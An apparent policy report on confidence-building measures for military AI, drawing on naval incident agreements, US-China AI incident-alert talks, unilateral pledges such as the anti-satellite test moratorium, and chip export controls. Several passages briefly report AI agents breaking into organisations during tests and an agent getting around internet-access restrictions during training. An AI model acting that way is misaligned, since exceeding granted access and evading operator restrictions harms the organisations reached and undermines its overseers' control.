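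The agreement also did little about submerged submarines. American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and again in 1993 while one was tracking the other near Russia's northern coast. A captain who is hiding from another vessel cannot signal to it without revealing his position, and neither side can photograph a violation underwater. In this respect, an AI agent inside a foreign network is more like a submarine than a destroyer.

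### The weaker record between the United States and China

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998. It provided for meetings between officers but contained no rules about distance, signals or simulated attacks. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American aircraft made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

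For hours, the American ambassador, a retired admiral, could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. When the governments did talk, each blamed the other's pilot, and they disagreed about whether American aircraft should have been spying so close to China. The officers' forum set up in 1998 did not help in the crisis. It had given the two militaries contacts for discussing safety, but no way to reach someone with authority on the day of an accident.

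More detailed rules followed in 2014. In April, 21 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which sets out signals and discourages dangerous acts such as aiming weapons. In November, the United States and China agreed on their own rules for encounters at sea, and they added rules for encounters in the air the next year. Neither agreement is legally binding. The April code also does not cover coast guards, though they and fishing militia carry out most of the harassment in the South China Sea.

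The codes did not end risky encounters. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had dangerously intercepted American aircraft more than 180 times in two years, more than in the previous decade. This is the American count, and China would call many of these intercepts a proper response to spying.

China and the United States may want different things from the rules. The Soviet navy sailed far from home and watched American ships, so it gained from rules that made surveillance safer. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China, and China objects to the surveillance itself. If the risk of a collision makes American commanders more cautious, a rule that removes that risk also takes some pressure off them. Chinese officials have reportedly compared such rules to giving seat belts to speeding drivers.

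Politics has also interrupted the meetings. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that China and the United States stopped meeting under the 1998 agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have met twice a year since. The Soviet and American navies continued their reviews through worse quarrels.

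A US-China military group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for air and sea encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). CNAS (2023), an American defence think tank, had recommended negotiating measures on military AI with China and continuing to seek crisis mechanisms "despite persistent challenges".

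### Rules for ships and aircraft without crews

The Incidents at Sea Agreement defines aircraft as manned military craft, so it does not cover drones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea and forced its operators to bring it down. Doing this to a crewed aircraft would have broken the agreement and risked killing its crew.

In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a new agreement for such cases. It would set rules, like the naval ones, for incidents that involve autonomous systems, such as drones that manoeuvre without a pilot. It would be a confidence-building measure, a step that states take to build trust and prevent unintended war, usually by telling each other more about what they are doing. The agreement would aim to prevent accidents from escalating and to reduce doubt about whether a person had intended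 what a machine did. They also suggested related measures such as marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of certain areas.

Rules of conduct suit drones at sea and in the air fairly well. Other crews can see a drone boat cutting across their path, and no navy gains much from accidental collisions. States have also reacted mildly to losing unmanned vehicles. China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate.

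Software would need more exact rules than captains do. To program a boat to show good seamanship, engineers must decide, among other things, how close is too close. The rules would then need fixed distances, which the Soviet Union wanted in 1972. Any particular number would be arbitrary, but that matters less when both sides want to avoid a collision, just as it matters little which side of the road drivers choose.

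A navy that wants to push a rival away can exploit the rival's predictable safety rules. If it knows that the rival's drone boats always turn aside at 500 metres, it can steer at them and clear a stretch of sea without firing. A human captain can discourage this by being unpredictable, but programmers would have to build unpredictability into the boats, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. An agreement would therefore have to forbid exploiting the other side's safety rules, and it would be hard to distinguish exploitation from ordinary navigation.

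A mild reaction to lost drones could also encourage more attacks on them. States might come to treat shooting down a drone as routine, much as water cannon became routine in the South China Sea. One of them might then misjudge a case in which the drone was guarding something important.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The closest the United States and China have come to a rule of conduct for AI is a promise to talk. During a visit to Beijing in May 2026, President Trump agreed with President Xi to start a new official dialogue on AI. The last one had taken place in May 2024, under President Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls the gap of more than two years remarkable given the number of incidents involving advanced AI.

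On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations.

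Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the White House later that week. An American fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese account described exchanging views on risks and benefits and jointly preventing misuse. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

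In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He said they had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" but also warned against illusions about their differences.

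A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a shared idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

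The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added little to the channel. The newsletter Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) found little new in the Chinese account beyond a promise to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The understanding Bessent described the next day concerned human control over military decisions, not alerts.

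The dialogue itself was to follow on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, which said that officials were preparing it within the trade consultations. Neither government appears to have published a result since. Three days before the scheduled date, Gilad Abiri suggested in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

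The choice of officials may be a weakness. In 1972 the people who commanded ships wrote the rules for ships, and officers who understood each other's work have reviewed them since. Bessent and He manage trade and finance. Their direct access to their presidents would help in a crisis, but neither runs AI systems or the agencies that use them. Attaching AI safety to trade talks also exposes it to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. If China suspends the trade talks in protest, the AI dialogue could stop too, as the maritime meetings stopped over Taiwan.

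Expectations for the talks were modest. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thought complicated cooperation.

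### How AI differs from ships

War on the Rocks (2026) judges the dialogue and channel to be confidence-building measures, since they would not restrain either country's AI and include no means of checking or enforcing anything. It argues that this also makes them possible, because a promise to communicate commits governments to much less than an AI arms control treaty would. Cheating on such a treaty would be hard to detect, and states would be reluctant to reveal what they could do. Governments that do not know how much military advantage AI will bring are also unlikely to accept limits on developing it.

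AI could make such communication more necessary, because a model that produces false or distorted evidence could mislead officers about what the other side is doing. Captains under the naval agreement did not face this problem, because they and their opponents were looking at the same sea.

The history of hotlines gives some grounds for optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the United States and Russia gave these centres a role in cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interfering in the American election. His message was as much an accusation as a reassurance, and a channel for AI incidents would probably carry both.

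Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks points out that such departures can at least give early warning, because a state that stops doing what others expect may be planning something. The article also warns that diplomats can come to value negotiation for its own sake and lose sight of the dangers they meant to reduce.

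The greatest difference from the naval case may be that the parties know less about what their own side has done. A captain knows whether he turned towards the other ship, but a government may not know that a company's agents have entered a foreign network, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests. Governments can report an intrusion through an incident channel only after someone has discovered it.

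A channel could even make an accident look worse if the government responsible has not yet discovered it. Without a channel, silence after an intrusion means very little. Once two governments have promised to report accidents, the victim may reason that an honest rival would have called by now and conclude that the intrusion was deliberate. The promise should therefore cover only the accidents a government knows about, and each side should say in advance how long its companies usually take to discover one.

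### Three draft triggers for an alert

The experts VOA interviewed suggested several kinds of incident that might justify an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the example of agents gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan, of Brookings, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson wanted both leaders to be told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems. Their suggestions can be turned into three draft rules.

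1. If a government learns that an AI agent run from its territory has entered a computer system in the other country without permission and without orders, it sends an alert within three days.
2. If a government has reason to think that an AI system run from its territory contributed to a failure of power, medical care or payments in the other country lasting more than six hours, it sends an alert within a day. The affected government may also ask, and is owed an answer within a day.
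3. If a government learns that an AI agent may be outside its operator's control and able to reach either country's nuclear command or early-warning systems, it tells the other leader's office within an hour.

These rules deal with accidents and are meant to help the victim tell an accident from a use of AI power. None of them would make a state confess to a deliberate attack.

#### Unauthorised access

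The first rule would produce too many false alerts. Suppose American companies notice 1,000 possible intrusions into Chinese systems in a year, and only 10 are real. A screening process that catches nine of the 10 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990 would produce 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. Chinese officials would find that roughly six in seven alerts were mistaken, and they might be slower to read later ones.

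Secrecy would be a problem for both sides, because the alert shows the recipient that its network has a weakness and reveals something about what the sender's models can do. The sender could leave out the model and the method and give only the time, the addresses the agent used, whether it is still running and whom to contact. The recipient could compare the times and addresses with its own records, which would make a false confession somewhat harder.

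The rules would depend on companies, because only they can see what their agents were told to do. Triolo said both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then agree on when to share those reports with each other. OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach suggests that a three-day deadline would do little if it began only when a company chose to tell its government.

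#### Serious harm

The second rule would cause fewer false alarms, because hospitals and power companies notice quickly when they cannot work, and few failures last six hours. Six hours is arbitrary, as any cutoff would be, but a government that misjudges it sends an unnecessary message or asks an unnecessary question, which is a much smaller mistake than starting a war over a red line.

The right to ask also makes the rule less dependent on companies, because the victim does not have to wait for a foreign laboratory to discover what its agents have done. The answer will still come mostly from that laboratory's records. If an American official asked the leading firms for an answer within a day, they might say only that they did not know yet. The rule should allow that reply and require another one later, since a hurried, false denial would do more damage than an honest delay.

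Secrecy would matter most if the sender had prepared a real attack. A state whose hackers had planted malware in a power grid could hardly admit that an AI agent had set it off early. It might instead claim that a company's software had escaped from a test. The victim could ask for evidence that a company would have and a spy agency would find hard to invent, such as the agent's task and the time someone stopped it. A capable agency could still forge this evidence, but it would need the company's help, so more people would know about the lie.

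#### Nuclear systems

Few incidents should fall under the third rule, but a false alarm would be very dangerous. Officers told that an unknown agent might be inside their warning network would start to doubt their screens. They might also suspect that the sender meant to cause that doubt just before an attack. The sender should therefore say plainly that it has not changed the readiness of its own forces, because the recipient can partly check that claim by satellite.

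Neither government would say much about its own nuclear networks. A recipient that thanked the sender for a useful warning would confirm that the network existed and that the agent had reached it. The rule should therefore require only an acknowledgement. Technical staff could discuss the details once the danger had passed, as naval officers do at their annual reviews.

The agent would probably belong to a military or an intelligence agency, in which case companies would matter less here. The government would then hold the records itself, but the officials who had them might not be allowed to share them with the people on the hotline. An hour is too short to arrange that permission, so leaders would have to grant it in advance.

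The second rule looks like the best place to start, because the victim can see the harm and start the conversation itself. Reports under the first rule would be more useful in a monthly list for technical staff than as urgent alerts. The list would also keep the channel in regular use. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline have exchanged test messages every hour for decades to make sure the line works before a president needs it.

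## Declaring a limit unilaterally

Rules for ships and alerts about AI accidents require two governments to agree on a text. A government can set a limit alone by announcing that it will not do something and asking others to follow. Many such announcements are moratoria, which are declared halts to an activity, usually voluntary and reversible.

A declaration can strengthen restraint that a government already practises. In the Korean War, Chinese leaders had to infer from American conduct that air bases in China were off limits. By publicly stating which act it rules out, a government makes the limit common knowledge and puts its own reputation at stake. The political scientist James Fearon called this "tying hands", because a leader loses little by making the promise but suffers for breaking it. Other governments can then adopt the same wording without negotiating, and they tend to converge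 on the first version.

A declaration can create a legal duty. In 1974 France said publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the International Court of Justice held that these statements bound it, although it had signed no agreement to stop. When France prepared to test underground in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The court refused because the earlier case had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

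### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites. The debris forced the crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members, to take shelter. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris committed the United States "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) says that no country had made such a declaration before, and that the United States wanted it to become an international norm.

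Each qualifying word leaves something out.

- "Destructive" limits the pledge to tests that break up a satellite in orbit. The United States may still fire the same missile at an empty point in space.
- "Direct-ascent" means that the missile flies up from Earth to its target. The pledge does not cover a satellite that manoeuvres close to another one and rams or grabs it.
- "Anti-satellite missile" leaves out lasers, jamming and hacking. It also leaves out missile defence, which uses similar interceptors.
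- "Testing" leaves out building these weapons, deploying them and firing them in a war.

Two American officials explained these choices that week at an event recorded in CSIS's *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons*. John Hill, of the Defense Department, said the pledge did not mention debris because all space operations create some. A qualifier such as "harmful" would have invited argument, and Russia had already claimed that its debris was harmless. It is much easier to establish whether a satellite has broken up. Hill added that the US government and others could track such a test from launch to impact. Eric Desautels, of the State Department, acknowledged that the pledge did not cover space-based weapons, and said that problems of definition and attribution made some of the wider threats harder to address.

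The narrow wording gave the pledge some of the nuclear line's advantages, because the act it rules out is discrete, visible and attributable. But it also meant that the pledge restrained very little. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, point out that firing at simulated targets can still help a country develop the weapon. Russia had tested in this way before November 2021.

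#### The UN vote and the states that joined

On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles from Earth, only the United States voted in favour. Of the other three, China and Russia voted against and India abstained. Iran also voted against.

Far fewer states made the pledge themselves. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, counted 37 by October 2023. By January 2025 the number was 38, including the United States, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, so apparently only one more state had joined in 15 months. Sooi found that one reason for the gap between votes and pledges is that some developing countries lacked the technical and legal expertise to judge what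 they would be committing to.

China and Russia opposed the resolution because they want a binding treaty against weapons in space, and they have proposed their own draft. Iran complained that the resolution had no means of verification. Russia and Iran argued that it would favour countries that had already tested over those that had not.

A Chinese representative whom Sooi interviewed objected that a state under severe threat might destroy a satellite to show its determination, and that the pledge was partly an attempt to take this option away. The representative also noted that when the United States shot down one of its own crippled satellites in 2008, it said it was protecting people on the ground, not conducting a test. The United States could do the same again without breaking the pledge.

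#### The pledge in 2026

No country is known to have carried out a destructive test of this kind since Russia's in 2021. This is weak evidence that the pledge works, because such tests were already rare. The four countries carried out one each between January 2007 and November 2021. If tests had continued at that rate and at random, the chance of seeing none between April 2022 and December 2026 would still have been a little over one in four.

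Military activity in space has grown in ways the pledge does not cover. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) reports that the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed in September 2026 that the United States had put weapons in orbit, but did not describe them. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* reports that in late October China tested a weapon designed to strike satellites about 200 miles up. Sources told Reuters that the test left no debris field. If so, the test would not have broken the American pledge even if China had joined it.

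The United States has also become less interested in UN diplomacy on space. In 2025 it opposed the annual UN resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, according to the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the 2022 pledge, and it has good reason to keep it, because few countries depend as much on satellites, which debris from anti-satellite tests can damage. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counted 2,773 pieces of this debris still in orbit, most of them probably from China's 2007 test.

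### Nuclear test moratoria

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain finished their own tests, then agreed to stop from 31 October, when talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but continued to observe the moratorium. At the end of 1959 he let the promise lapse, saying that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

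The moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. At the end of August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. Dozens more followed within about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September. It was far behind, because the Soviet Union had evidently prepared while the moratorium was in force.

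The moratorium failed even though large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect. It failed because both sides still wanted to develop new warheads, and the disadvantages of stopping grew as relations worsened. Each side could also point to a reason it was no longer bound by its promise. The Soviet government, for example, cited the French tests.

A narrower declaration did better. In June 1963 President Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. They could accept it because it let them keep testing underground.

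The present moratoria on nuclear testing date from the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union declared one in October 1991, France followed in April 1992 and the US Congress imposed one that autumn. France resumed testing in 1995, exploded six more devices and then stopped for good. China declared its moratorium in July 1996, right after a final test. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature two months later but has never entered into force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared moratoria too. From then until the end of 2025, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device.

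Since October 2025, the dispute has been partly about what "test" means. On 30 October President Trump said he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin nevertheless told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that monitors the test ban said it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test.

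That organisation can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The United States reads the ban as covering explosions of any size, including those too small to detect reliably. A government can therefore suspect its rivals of cheating with very small tests and use that suspicion to justify its own tests.

### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defence. He did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return. A treaty banning these weapons followed in 1972, and the Soviet Union was one of the states that administered it. But the treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme from about 1973, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military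 plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of such weapons and assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. The United States really had destroyed its weapons, but vaccine laboratories look much like weapons laboratories, so it was as hard for outsiders to confirm American restraint as to detect Soviet cheating.

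The United States gave up little through Nixon's declaration, which led to a treaty, but breaches were very hard to detect. The declaration ended one large programme and helped to make biological weapons illegitimate, though it did not protect the United States from its main rival.

### Whether states give up only what they no longer need

A sceptic can argue that these declarations only announced decisions that governments had already made for other reasons. The anti-satellite pledge fits this argument well. Panda and Silverstein say that it largely codified American practice since 2008, and that the United States had not announced any plan since the Cold War to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile. Nixon had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and his advisers saw little military use for biological weapons. France and China stopped testing nuclear weapons only after finishing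 the tests they wanted.

The American test moratorium of 1992 is harder for the sceptic to explain. President George H. W. Bush thought the country still needed underground tests, but he signed the moratorium into law because Congress had attached it to a spending bill that also funded a huge particle accelerator in Texas. The government later spent billions of dollars on computer simulations and laboratory experiments to maintain its warheads without exploding them. The halt came first and did much to reduce the need for tests.

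The sceptic is mostly right about why governments make these promises, but a government's needs can change after it has made one. A future American president who wanted to destroy a satellite in a test would have to explain why the United States no longer considered this reckless. That might be easy, especially after a Chinese or Russian test, but nobody could demand an explanation if the United States had never made the pledge.

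A promise that requires no sacrifice from one country may require a large one from another. The United States already knew that it could shoot down a satellite, while a country that had never done so would have to give up the chance to prove that it could. A declarer that wants others to follow therefore has to choose an act that they can also give up without losing much. Breaches also need to be visible, so that followers can tell whether the declarer is keeping its word.

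### Pauses and pledges by AI companies

AI companies have made the best-known declarations of restraint on AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

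The original pledge did not meet the conditions for success. Anthropic could lose its market position by pausing, and a pause became more damaging as its competitors improved. Outsiders could not easily see whether its safety measures had fallen behind. A competitor that copied the pledge would have risked the same loss with no assurance that anyone else would stop. The revised policy is probably a more honest account of what the company would do, but every leading company could now refuse to pause because another was close behind.

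Several companies did pause later that year, after accidents. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

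In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

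The companies gave something up by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence of restraint than a promise about a distant future. But each company set its own terms, and outsiders could not check whether it kept to them. The pauses were meant to prevent accidents, and they did not limit what a government might do with the finished models.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a promise that was easier to copy. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and the first company to do it does not fall far behind. It could also make later promises to pause easier to check, provided the evaluators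 are allowed to publish what they find.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

### Why governments will not promise to slow down

President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Chinese government has not offered to slow its developers either. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI agents and smart devices through most of the economy by 2027.

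A promise to slow development would resemble the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 more than the anti-satellite pledge. Both governments expect large benefits from better AI, and neither could be sure that the other had stopped. A secret training run would also be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A government could sacrifice much less by promising to give up one harmful use of AI, since it can continue to build better models.

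### Making restraint credible

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the hardest version of such a promise. They suppose that the United States might develop AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against any rival indefinitely. They doubt that this is certain or even possible. But a rival that expected it to happen might start a war to stop the project, so the United States could benefit from showing that it would not use such power to threaten other countries' survival.

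They give two reasons why a rival might not believe such a promise. Power shifts, so a penalty that matters to the United States today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may become more aggressive when they no longer fear retaliation.

In the paper's simple model, an aggressive government would gain V by dominating its rival and lose m by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. If domination is worth 100 and the damage to its reputation is 20, it still gains 80 by breaking the promise. The damage might also be smaller than usual, because American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them.

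Spending money in advance to prove good intentions does not help either. Suppose a war would cost each side 30. A peaceful government would pay up to 30 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay the same amount, because it would avoid the war and then gain 100. The rival therefore cannot tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make domination less attractive or harder to carry out. One is escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Another is to build weapons that work only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest admit that such ideas are speculative and far outside normal policy. Rivals would also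 have to confirm that no secret chips or unrestricted weapons existed.

More ordinary measures include appointing officials known for restraint, giving Congress more say over first strikes, and training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. None would be enough alone, but the rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that decisive AI is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate. The combined risk of domination is 12.5 percent. Reducing the last figure to 30 percent would lower the risk to 7.5 percent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look like the worse choice.

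This is a reasonable case for trying several modest measures, though how much they would help depends on what the rival already believes. A Chinese leader already convinced that the United States wanted domination would see the same measures as deception. The analysis is more encouraging for smaller promises, such as a promise not to cause blackouts in peacetime. A government gains much less from causing one blackout than from dominating the world, so ordinary damage to its reputation might be enough to deter it.

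### A draft declaration

A government could unilaterally declare a limit on its use of AI, as the United States did for anti-satellite tests. It might begin with this sentence: "In peacetime, we will not use a cyber operation, with or without AI, to cut off electricity or hospital care in another country." The government would then need to test how a clever rival, or its own lawyers, could interpret each part.

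- "In peacetime" is too weak. Russia called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", and a government could similarly argue over whether a crisis counts as peace. "Except in an armed conflict already under way" is better, because it depends on whether fighting has started. It also stops a government from excusing a blackout as the first act of a war.
- "We" covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and anyone acting on their orders. It does not cover a private company whose agents escape from a test. A government that included such companies would be promising something it could not guarantee.
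- "Will not" has no end date and does not depend on what others do. Adding "as long as others refrain" might please a suspicious parliament, but governments would then argue about who had broken the limit first, as they did over nuclear tests.
- "Use" means a deliberate act. If the government's own software caused a blackout by mistake, it could deny having broken its promise. It would have to explain the accident quickly to be believed.
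- "A cyber operation" excludes missiles and sabotage by hand. Other rules already cover those, and adding them would turn the sentence into a treaty on war.
- "With or without AI" adds nothing to the legal scope, since "a cyber operation" already includes both. It is still worth keeping, because it tells the victim that there is no need to prove how much of the work AI did.
- "Cut off" describes a result that customers and patients notice. "Disrupt" would also cover a slow hospital website. But "cut off" permits spying and planting malware for later, which is the largest gap in the promise.
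- "Electricity or hospital care" is short enough to remember. "Critical infrastructure" would protect more, but each government would define it differently.
- "In another country" would let China cut off Taiwan's electricity, because it regards Taiwan as part of China. "Anywhere" avoids the question of who owns a territory.

The revised sentence reads: "Except in an armed conflict already under way, we will not use a cyber operation, with or without AI, to cut off electricity or hospital care anywhere."

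Most governments could easily make this promise, since they have little to gain from causing blackouts in peacetime, and they could copy it without building or destroying anything. Its weakness is that investigators cannot trace a cyberattack as quickly as trackers can follow a missile from its launch site. Russia, which Western governments blamed for the blackouts in Ukraine, might refuse to join, or might sign and deny any violations.

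Before declaring the limit, a president should also find out what the country's own agencies have already done. If they have planted malware in a foreign power grid, a mistake could break the promise within days. The agencies would have to remove the malware or make sure no AI agent could set it off without an order.

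## Restraining economic coercion

The draft declaration on blackouts would still let a government close another country's factories by refusing to sell them a vital part. Economic coercion means harming another country's economy, or threatening to harm it, to change its government's decisions. Governments also cut off trade for other reasons, such as keeping weapons technology from an enemy. AI is well suited to coercion because a few companies in a few countries supply most of the advanced chips, refined minerals and leading models that others need.

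### How control of a hub becomes a weapon

Weaponized interdependence is the use of control over a hub in a global network to spy on others or cut them off. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that trade networks tend to concentrate power. Many scholars had expected these networks to spread power around, because every country would depend on the others.

In simple models of how networks grow, a newcomer is more likely to connect to members that already have many connections. If the chance is proportional to the number of connections, a bank linked to 50 others is ten times as likely to gain the next link as a bank linked to five, so small early leads grow. People also prefer a service that others already use. Once a network has formed around a hub, leaving is difficult unless many members leave together. The companies that built these hubs wanted efficiency or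 profit, and accidentally gave governments a source of power.

A government can use a hub in two ways. It can read the information passing through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that let guards watch every inmate. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal or physical authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that can make its operator obey. A state may be able to do one but not the other. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could use American internet companies for surveillance but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off.

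SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, shows both effects. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. In 1992 it refused to share its records with an international anti-money-laundering body, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain them. SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In March 2012 the European Union (EU), under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks and was part of the 2015 deal. After the United States left the deal in 2018, SWIFT cut off major Iranian banks again, despite the EU's opposition.

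Farrell and Newman quote Joanna Caytas, who called disconnection from SWIFT the financial equivalent of "crossing the nuclear threshold". That may fairly describe the damage, but governments have not treated disconnection as a threshold. They disconnected Iranian banks twice and several Russian banks in 2022, and each time they chose which banks to cut off. Because governments can choose how many banks to disconnect, they have no obvious place to stop.

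### American controls on advanced chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, even after a foreign company has built them into a server.

The United States still bars the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, from China, but it has eased its policy on the previous generation. Since January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Before that, they presumed that such applications should be denied. Each H200 must pass through the United States for inspection, and the government collects a 25 percent import duty on it there, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga,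 as it happened*.

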